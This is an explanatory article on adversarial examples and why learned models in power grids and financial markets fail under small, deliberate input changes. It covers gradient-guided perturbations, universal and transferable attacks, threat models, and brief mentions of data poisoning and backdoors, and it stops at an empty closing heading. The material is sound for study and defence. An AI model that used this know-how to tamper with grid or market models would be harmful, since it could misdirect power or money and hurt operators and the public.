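# Adversarial examples in energy and finance, and why small input changes can cause large failures

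## What an adversarial example is, and where grids and markets use learned models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes too faint for a person to notice made image classifiers with excellent test scores mislabel photographs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues trace the phenomenon back further, to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Electricity companies and banks now also run trained models, whose wrong outputs can move power or money.

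### Models, losses and gradients

A trained (or learned) model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer has set using past data. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the voltage at each substation, or the last fifty prices of a share. A classifier turns that list into one of a fixed set of labels, such as "stable" or "unstable". A forecaster turns it into a quantity, such as tomorrow's peak demand in megawatts. A controller turns it into an action, such as how fast to discharge a battery, and that action then changes the controller's next input.

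Every possible input to a classifier can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input. The classifier divides this space into labeled regions, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. If an input lies close to the boundary, a small change can move it to the other side and change its label.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong an output is. For a forecaster, it might be the square of the error; for a classifier, it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss on past data. Each step uses the gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter, that show how quickly the loss rises or falls when that parameter alone changes slightly. The same calculation can be done for the input numbers while the parameters stay fixed. If the loss rises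 by 5 for each unit added to the first input number and by only 0.1 for each unit added to the second, a small error in the first changes the loss fifty times as much as an equal error in the second. Someone who knows these slopes can choose the most harmful small changes instead of relying on chance.

### The formal definition

Write *x* for the original input, *y* for its correct label, *f* for the model and δ for the perturbation, the change added to the input. In the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, *x* + δ is an adversarial example if

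$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

The bars stand for a measure of size, and ε is the perturbation limit, the largest change the test allows. Researchers often also require that the model labeled the unaltered *x* correctly, though some count any change of label.

The definition assumes that a change as small as ε leaves the correct answer the same. This is a safe assumption for the photograph of a panda in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), where the two pictures look identical to the human eye. On a grid, however, if the real voltage drops slightly when the system is already near its limit, the grid may become unstable, and a classifier that changes its answer is then correct. The definition fits changes to the data that leave the grid's actual state the same.

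Forecasters raise a different difficulty, since they have no boundary between right and wrong. A test must either fix the error that counts as a failure or report the worst-case loss, which Carlini and colleagues write (in slightly different symbols) as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The formula averages, over the test inputs, the largest loss *L* that a permitted perturbation can cause. Results for classifiers are usually given as clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the strongest perturbation tried within the limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, so testers approximate it by searching. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which a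 better search could lower but not raise.

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation by its largest single change, written ℓ∞, or by its Euclidean length, written ℓ2, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Suppose a model reads the voltage at three substations in per unit (p.u.), meaning as a fraction of the nominal voltage. The readings are (1.00, 0.98, 1.02) and the perturbation is (0.01, −0.02, 0.02). The largest single change is 0.02, and the Euclidean length is √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03. A perturbation of (0, 0, 0.03), which changes only one reading, has the same Euclidean length, but its largest single change is 0.03. A limit of 0.02 on the largest single change would therefore allow only the first perturbation, while a limit of 0.03 on Euclidean length would allow both.

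The gap between the measures widens as inputs get longer. If a hundred readings all move by 0.02, the largest single change is still 0.02, but the Euclidean length is 0.2. An ε quoted without its measure and units therefore means very little. Carlini and colleagues add that the right measure depends on the task. For yes-or-no inputs, it makes more sense to count how many have changed. In some settings the change doesn't have to be small; disguised malware, for example, only has to keep working. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, includes accounting plausibility among the constraints in finance, meaning that altered accounts still have to add up.

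### Noise, faults, tampering and change

Models often receive bad inputs, usually without any attacker involved, and random noise is the most common kind. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Perturbations made for a particular model, with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, cut that model's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

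Random testing gives little warning of rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search might find one directly, so engineers may want an adversarial test even if they don't expect an attacker.

A faulty sensor may freeze, drift or drop out. Such faults are routine, and they don't depend on the model that uses the sensor's data. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. According to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months.

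Poisoning, or tampering with training data, happens earlier. The attacker changes the records from which the model learns, so the finished model is defective and may err even on inputs that nobody has altered. An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged. In a backdoor attack, as Vassilev and colleagues classify it, the attacker must tamper with both the training data and the input, first planting a response through the data and later triggering it with a marked input.

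Ordinary changes in conditions can also make a model fail. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how COVID-19 restrictions affected PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Weekday peak load fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, and relationships in older data stopped holding. A forecasting model in that position fails because conditions no longer match its training data, whereas an adversarial example can make a model fail on a normal day with an input that looks typical.

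### Threat models

Whether a system is at risk depends on who could alter its inputs, and how. A threat model is an explicit set of assumptions about this. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. A bank, for example, may worry more about a fraudulent payment classified as legitimate than a legitimate payment classified as fraudulent. Capabilities cover which inputs the attacker can change and by how much. Knowledge includes what the attacker can see, such as the current input or the model's outputs.

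Tests are usually labelled by what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box test, the attacker does not, but may be able to submit inputs and read the results. In a grey-box test, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box testing is the most common because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box attacker with the same powers to alter inputs, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

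This choice makes a white-box failure rate a poor guide to how often a real outsider would succeed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, goes further and says that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Real attackers may also use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing a perturbation.

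Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attacks to small changes matches real threats poorly, but they argue that a model that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This seems right for images, but it assumes that a real attacker has at least as much freedom as the test grants, and in grids and markets the attacker may have less. Most tests edit the model's input numbers directly. A believable set of voltage readings, however, has to agree with the physics of the network, and entries in an order book (an exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, with prices and sizes) are offers that somebody may accept. Vassilev and colleagues report the same problem in cybersecurity, where methods carried over from images produced adversarial examples that were infeasible in practice. A failure under a small ε is therefore worth investigating,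 but how much it proves depends on whether the perturbation could occur.

Ignorance of the model or of the current input offers less protection than one might expect. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that misleads a model on many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, tested six image networks on 50,000 photographs that had played no part in computing the perturbations. For each network a single faint pattern changed the label of between 78% and 94% of the photographs. No pixel value moved by more than 10, where the largest value in an average image was about 250. (These rates count changed labels, so they include some photographs that the network had wrong to begin with.)

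The patterns also transferred, meaning that a perturbation made for one model misled others. Each pattern changed at least 39% of the labels on each of the other five networks. Transfer can be much weaker. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% in other models, depending on the pair. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

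### Learned models in power grids

Grid engineers want learned models to forecast demand, wind and solar output, and the charge left in batteries. They also want classifiers that assess stability by estimating whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or a power station, and models that detect faults or oscillations in a stream of measurements or advise control-room staff on what to do next. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, chose five uses for their maturity and the sector's interest: renewable forecasting, dynamic security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection and management of congested lines. Its survey of 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, is weak evidence of deployment because it covered uses under consideration together with uses in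 service.

Forecasting is the application most clearly in daily use. In August 2025 ERCOT had two learned forecasting tools in service, one for battery charge and one for large flexible loads (big customers whose consumption can change quickly). Both update hourly and forecast from two hours to a week ahead, and staff consult them when analysing market problems. A learned detector of price anomalies was still in development, while oscillation detection and operator advice from language models were listed only as potential uses.

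The main forecast in the Texas tools averages seven models, most of them decision trees or combinations of trees, and a neural network adds forecasts for some extreme weather. A decision tree is a chain of if-then questions. Its output moves in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and results from neural networks don't automatically apply to it. Vassilev and colleagues find adversarial examples widespread across model types, which is a reason to test the trees but can't replace testing them.

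PJM's experience shows some practical limits of learned models. Walter and colleagues describe a learned forecast of power exchanged with neighbouring grids that tested very well but fell out of use because PJM lacked the staff to maintain it. PJM also dropped a detector of unusual local loads because nobody could act on what it flagged. Internal discussion of a method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan.

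Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that inconsistent or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted. Such a utility would struggle to tell whether a bad output arose because someone had altered the input. The US Department of Energy is funding tools that include real-time support for operators, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. By contrast, Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, covers ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on planning new grid connections, a task that leaves people time to check the answer.

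### Learned models in finance

Financial firms have gone further. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 firms, vendors and regulators for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 81% of the financial firms were adopting AI at some level. Adoption was 57% for fraud detection, which sorts payments or accounts into suspicious and normal, and 54% for credit risk modelling, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Both figures count firms "at Pilot stage or beyond", so they include trials as well as daily use.

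British figures are older. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* puts adoption at around 75% of surveyed firms. That figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had 118 responses, and a new survey is under way. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) describes fraud detection in live contact centres and insists that these are production systems. techUK is a trade body for technology companies and has an interest in that conclusion, but the Cambridge figures make it believable for fraud detection.

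It is less clear how much these models decide by themselves. Zeng and colleagues describe them as primary decision engines that block transactions, approve credit or rebalance portfolios with little human review. In the Cambridge survey, four of the five most common uses were back-office functions such as process automation and software engineering. This suggests that the description fits some pipelines better than the industry as a whole.

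Trading is the hardest area for outsiders to study. Learned models predict prices over the next seconds or days, or handle execution, which means splitting a large order into smaller ones to move the price as little as possible. Zeng and colleagues list algorithmic trading among the established uses of AI, but note that proprietary data and deployment settings make it harder to reproduce results directly. Published robustness tests of trading models therefore mostly concern models that researchers built themselves, and outsiders cannot check how closely those resemble the models firms use.

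## Why trained networks react strongly to small changes

Researchers don't agree on a single cause of adversarial examples. They have several explanations, each with some evidence, and most of these can be true at once. An early guess was that neural networks are so nonlinear that tiny pockets of inputs they get wrong are scattered among the inputs they get right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed nearly the opposite in 2014, that networks behave too much like weighted sums, in which thousands of tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the result.

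### Small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its score is

$$w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

and it might answer "stable" when the score is above zero and "unstable" when it is below. A perturbation δ moves the score by *w*·δ, whatever the original input was. If each input may move by at most ε, the score rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. Nothing cancels, and the shift is

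$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|).$$

Now suppose that a coin toss decides the direction of each change. The ups and downs mostly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}.$$

One study of voltage stability used 3,900 inputs. If every weight is 0.01 in size and each input can change by at most ε = 0.01, each input can move the score by up to 0.0001. In the worst case, these shifts add up to 3,900 × 0.0001 = 0.39. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical total shift is 0.0001 × √3,900, or about 0.006, which is smaller by a factor of √3,900, or about 62. A random perturbation would match the worst case only if all 3,900 inputs happened to move in the harmful direction, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10¹¹⁷⁴.

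If the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.62. Changing every input by 1% of its standard deviation can therefore move the score by 0.39, which is more than 60% of the score's standard deviation.

The factor of √*n* is the maximum, reached only when all the weights are equal in size. If one weight is much larger than the rest, the worst case and the random case are almost the same. The gap is widest for models that rely a little on each of many inputs. The factor also applies only when random errors are independent, which is not always true of instruments. If a model's weights are all positive, a calibration fault that raises every reading by ε produces the worst case without any attacker.

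*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested the idea on logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability. The model had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and got 1.6% of them wrong. With adversarial changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily. The paper also found that training with random noise gave little protection against adversarial changes. Networks trained on digits with random noise in every pixel got between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

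Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. A common one, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Near any given input, a network made of these units acts like a linear model whose weights are the slopes of the network's score. This near-linear behavior would also explain transfer and universal perturbations. If the effect of a change depends on its direction and not on the exact starting point, one perturbation can work on many inputs. Models that learn the same task from similar data should also end up with similar weights. In one test, researchers made adversarial digits for a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier. On the digits that both got wrong, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging twelve separately trained networks did not help much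 either, since the average still got 91.1% of the adversarial digits wrong. These results are evidence against the idea that each network has its own random blind spots.

The strict version of the linear account has failed a direct test. A ReLU network is made of exactly linear pieces, and if linearity fully explained adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that a path in the adversarial direction crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that the slopes must change along the way, because attacks that recompute them several times work better than attacks that compute them once. Both objections rule out exact linearity, but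 they are less damaging to the idea that small effects add up, since a slope can change many times along a path and still be positive for most of it.

### The link to errors under random noise

There is a way to check how far a network departs from a linear model without looking inside it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the fact that the boundary of a linear classifier is flat. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in a correctly labelled input, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The distance *d* from the input to the nearest error is then

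$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, that number is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The size of the noise depends on the number of inputs, which does not appear in this formula. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of *n* inputs has a typical Euclidean length of σ√*n*. With σ = 0.1 and three inputs, that length is 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the nearest error. With 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour photograph, it is 5.54. A model that fails on only 1% of such noisy pictures must have an error more than 20 times closer to the clean picture than the noisy ones are. This fits the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, where noise about sixteen times larger than the perturbation did less harm.

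Ford and colleagues then measured both quantities for several image networks, and most results lay close to the line for a linear model. For one photograph, a network gave a particular wrong label to 0.1% of the noisy copies. The nearest input with that label should be at a distance of 0.246 according to the formula, and a search found one at 0.189. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as expected from the networks' performance in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require assuming a strangely shaped boundary.

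Noise tests take little compute, so an engineer can use how often a classifier fails under noise to estimate roughly how near its closest failure is. The estimate can be wrong, however. The network that departed most from the line had been trained on adversarial examples, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

### What high-dimensional geometry forces

The formula for *d* applies to flat boundaries, but part of the argument holds for boundaries of any shape. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that is not extremely small. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors fill such a region, most correctly labelled inputs must have an error nearby.

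In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial examples using a task simple enough for mathematical proof. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which sphere the point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A deliberate search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

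They also proved a limit that applies to every possible model. If a model gets a share *p* of the inner sphere right, with *p* at least one half, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23. Making a network slightly more robust on this task therefore requires a far lower error rate, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained were already close to the limit.

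Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved similar results for other data. Suppose a classifier gives a label to at most half of a sphere in *n* dimensions. A random input that really belongs to that class is then either misclassified already or within ε of a misclassified point, with probability at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

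Here the radius is 1 and ε is a distance along the surface. *V* measures how concentrated the class is. It equals the class's peak density divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere, so a class spread evenly over half of the sphere has *V* = 2. With *V* = 2 and ε = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs are vulnerable in 500 dimensions, and all but about four in a billion are vulnerable in 3,900 dimensions.

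Real data are far more concentrated than that. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the same must be true of voltage readings that obey the physics of a power network. *V* can then be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. The corresponding theorem for inputs between 0 and 1 is also weak when ε limits the largest change to any single input value, as it does in most tests. Shafahi and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability more to the distribution of the data than to the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere result alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

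Gilmer and colleagues measured how far real networks are from a geometric limit on robustness. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, yet the average distance from a random digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was 1.3. Geometry therefore allows a digit classifier to be about five times as robust as this network without losing accuracy, so something about how networks learn must explain the difference.

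### Too few data or too few parameters

Perhaps the training data determine the right answers for typical inputs but not for all the inputs around them. This can happen in the sphere task, on which Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network. Its boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and it makes no errors only if each number lies between 0.59 and 1. All 500 ended up in that range when the network trained on new examples throughout. When it reused a million examples, 325 of the numbers ended up outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The wrong numbers offset one another on a typical input, so ordinary testing would never reveal them, but an adversarial search can find the directions in which they don't offset one another.

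More training can even make the problem worse. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and errors appeared after 1,000 steps. Standard training is designed to lower the average loss and has no penalty for rare failures.

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier when the classes have bell-shaped distributions in *d* dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues summarise this bound as growing with √*d*, which is again about 62 for 3,900 inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) says more cautiously that robust training "can require" many more samples. The theorem covers an idealised case, and real data may be easier or harder.

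In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke made a parallel argument about model size. Suppose a model with *p* parameters and *d* inputs fits *n* noisy training examples more closely than the noise justifies. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, its steepest slope must be at least of the order of √(*nd*/*p*). A model needs about *n* parameters to fit the examples, but about *nd* to fit them smoothly. A model with thousands of inputs may therefore need thousands of times more parameters to be smooth than it needs to fit the examples. The theorem gives only a minimum for the steepest slope, so a large model may still not be smooth.

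### Fragile features that carry real information

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial errors come from learning too well, whereas the explanations so far treat them as mistakes that better learning would remove. A feature, in their sense, is any number that a model can compute from its input. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation. Some useful features are not robust. They help predict the label on ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input reverses them. Training for accuracy does not discourage a model from using these features.

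The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers picked a random new class for each training image, perturbed the image faintly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A person might see a photograph of a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they used the same wrong class for every image of a given class, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently give wrong answers on the test. The new network still scored 43.7%. The faint perturbations must have carried real information about the classes, because the new network had almost nothing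 else to learn from.

In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the data and not only from the training method.

The most accurate model can be fragile. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with bell-shaped distributions, for which the best classifier is linear. When the features are independent, it weights each one by its average signal divided by its variance. For example, the average reading of two neighbouring voltage sensors might typically be 0.02 p.u. above some midpoint when the grid is stable and 0.02 p.u. below it when the grid is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the two readings might typically be +0.001 when the grid is stable and −0.001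 when it is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Both features are equally informative, but the weights are 0.02/0.0004 = 50 for the average and 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000 for the difference.

A typical stable case scores 1 on each feature, or 2 in total. If the reading with the negative sign in the difference rises by 0.001 and the other falls by 0.001, the average does not change, but the difference goes from +0.001 to −0.001 and the total falls from 2 to 0, exactly on the boundary. Lowering both readings by 0.001 would reduce the total by only 0.05. The difference is worth using because it improves accuracy, but it also makes the classifier fragile.

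Critics accept the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues more readily than their paper's title, which says that adversarial examples are features, not bugs. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the split between fragile and robust features. It finds that many fragile features respond to small patterns that occur together with robust ones, so a perturbation can look meaningless and still relate to something a person would recognise.

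### Features that share directions inside a network

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store information. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept, such as "has wheels", corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network uses more concepts than that, some of the directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Let the vector **v**ᵢ be the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, and let *a*ᵢ be the strength with which that concept is present. The network's reading for concept *j* is then

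$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j).$$

The sum is interference from all the other concepts. It stays small on ordinary inputs because only a few concepts are present at once. An adversarial perturbation can slightly activate many concepts in a combination that never occurs naturally, so that the interference adds up. Small effects add up in the same way in the linear account, but across pixels instead of concepts.

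In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small artificial networks where they knew the correct answer for every possible input. When a layer had enough dimensions to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Adversarial examples appeared when the network had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped. The perturbations pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from those overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

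The same experiments also tested transfer, which is how often perturbations made for one network work on another. When the inputs were statistically independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. Pairing up the inputs raised transfer to 33%. When correlations linked all the inputs, the networks had nearly identical arrangements, and transfer reached 98%. This might explain why published transfer rates vary so much. It also suggests that two grid or market models trained on the same strongly correlated data would share weaknesses, even if different teams built them.

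The pattern was weaker in image networks. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification and compared each perturbation's effect on the classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

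Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may even be the main cause. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they found only indirect evidence that this training reduced superposition, and they could not test whether superposition made the network more vulnerable, because nobody can yet measure or control it in a real network. The logistic regression whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% counts against superposition being the main cause, since it has no hidden layer in which concepts could overlap.

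### The newest theory

Salvatore and colleagues return to geometry but measure a different object. Earlier theorems concerned the number of inputs or the shape of the data. Salvatore and colleagues look at the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including inputs that look like nothing to a person. They estimate how many dimensions this set fills with the participation ratio, which is calculated from the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

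$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

Three equal variances give 3, while one large variance and two near zero give about 1.

On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 input values, real photographs of one class filled about 10 dimensions by this measure, while the set of inputs that a standard network confidently assigned to that class filled about 3,060. If the inputs classified as "cat" extend in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is bound to be close to one of them. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from very low to full.

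The theory predicts that networks with smaller sets are more robust, and this held across 18 networks. The most robust ones classified about 70% of perturbed images correctly. Their sets filled about 250 dimensions, far fewer than 3,060 but still far more than real photographs do. Random samples from the sets of standard networks look like noise, but samples from the most robust networks began to look like horses, dogs or deer for a few classes.

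This adds a property of the trained model that researchers can measure and might be able to change, whereas the number of inputs is usually fixed. However, the evidence is a correlation, and part of it may come from the method. Salvatore and colleagues made their samples by changing random noise until the network was confident. A small change is enough for a fragile network, so its samples stay close to the original noise, which fills almost every dimension. High dimension and short distance could therefore both measure the same weakness. A stronger test would be to train a network specifically to shrink these sets and see whether it becomes more robust.

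### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts describe different parts of one process. The linear account explains how many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. The fragile-features account explains why training puts weight on sensitive directions, and superposition describes how a network with limited capacity creates more of them. The link to noise gives an estimate of how close the resulting errors are to a given input, and the geometric theorems set an upper limit on that distance.

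The accounts conflict over what is necessary for adversarial examples to exist. Untrained networks have them despite having learned no features, so fragile features in the data cannot be the only cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reviews a series of proofs for networks with random weights. In fully connected ones, a change of roughly 1/√*d* of the input's length is enough, where *d* is the number of inputs. For 3,900 inputs, that is about 1.6%. Having many inputs can therefore cause adversarial examples without fragile features in the data. But the number of inputs cannot be the only cause either, because a network learned from the perturbations to recognise 63.3% of photographs, which would have been impossible if they were meaningless.

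Researchers still disagree about how the number of inputs affects a model's vulnerability. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that more inputs make models more vulnerable, including to perturbations that aim for one particular wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues give an example of image classes for which they find no fundamental link between input count and vulnerability. These findings are compatible if extra inputs are harmful mainly when they give a model new weak signals to use, and do little harm when they only repeat information it already has.

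The explanations also suggest different remedies. If the main cause is too little data, more examples should help without any change in method. If it is fragile features, a more robust model has to give up some useful information and may lose accuracy. If it is superposition, a wider network should be more robust than a narrow one with the same accuracy.

### Long sensor records and price histories

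Almost all of this research used images or artificial data, so applying it to grids and markets is an inference. But the arithmetic is easy to apply to them. Sixty-five sensors with sixty readings each give a model 3,900 inputs. An order book with ten prices and ten sizes on each side has 40 numbers, so a hundred successive snapshots give 4,000. Both totals are higher than the number of inputs in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

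Readings from nearby sensors or successive moments are also strongly correlated, so the real data vary in far fewer than 3,900 ways. A perturbation that must look physically plausible therefore has fewer ways to do harm. If only 100 of the 3,900 inputs in the linear example could change, the worst shift would be 0.01 instead of 0.39. But correlation also makes the differences between some readings, such as those from the two voltage sensors, small and nearly constant in normal operation, and a model that uses such differences to make predictions will give them large weights. How vulnerable a grid model is thus depends heavily on whether anything checks that its inputs are consistent with one another.

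Weak signals make predictions easier to reverse, and signals in finance are especially weak. Suppose a linear model predicts whether a price will rise or fall, and each input is a weak signal plus independent noise of standard deviation σ. A typical example would lie 2.33σ from the decision boundary if the model were right 99% of the time, but only about 0.67σ away if it were right 52% of the time. With 3,900 inputs and weights of equal size, changing each input by about 1% of σ would be enough to reverse half of the 52% model's predictions, compared with nearly 4% for the 99% model.

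Noise also gets into the weights. An ordinary least-squares forecast chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on past data. Suppose it has 3,900 independent inputs and 13,900 past observations, the target is pure noise, and every variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The correct weights are all zero, but chance patterns in the data give the fitted weights a typical size of 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the worst perturbation moves the forecast by about 0.31, almost as far as in the first example, even though this model has no predictive power. Adding 5,000 more useless inputs without more observations raises that to about 1.0, equal to the target's standard deviation. Penalties that keep weights small reduce the effect. More observations would too, but a longer price history is often impossible to get, while extra inputs are easy to add.

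## What tests on power-system models have found

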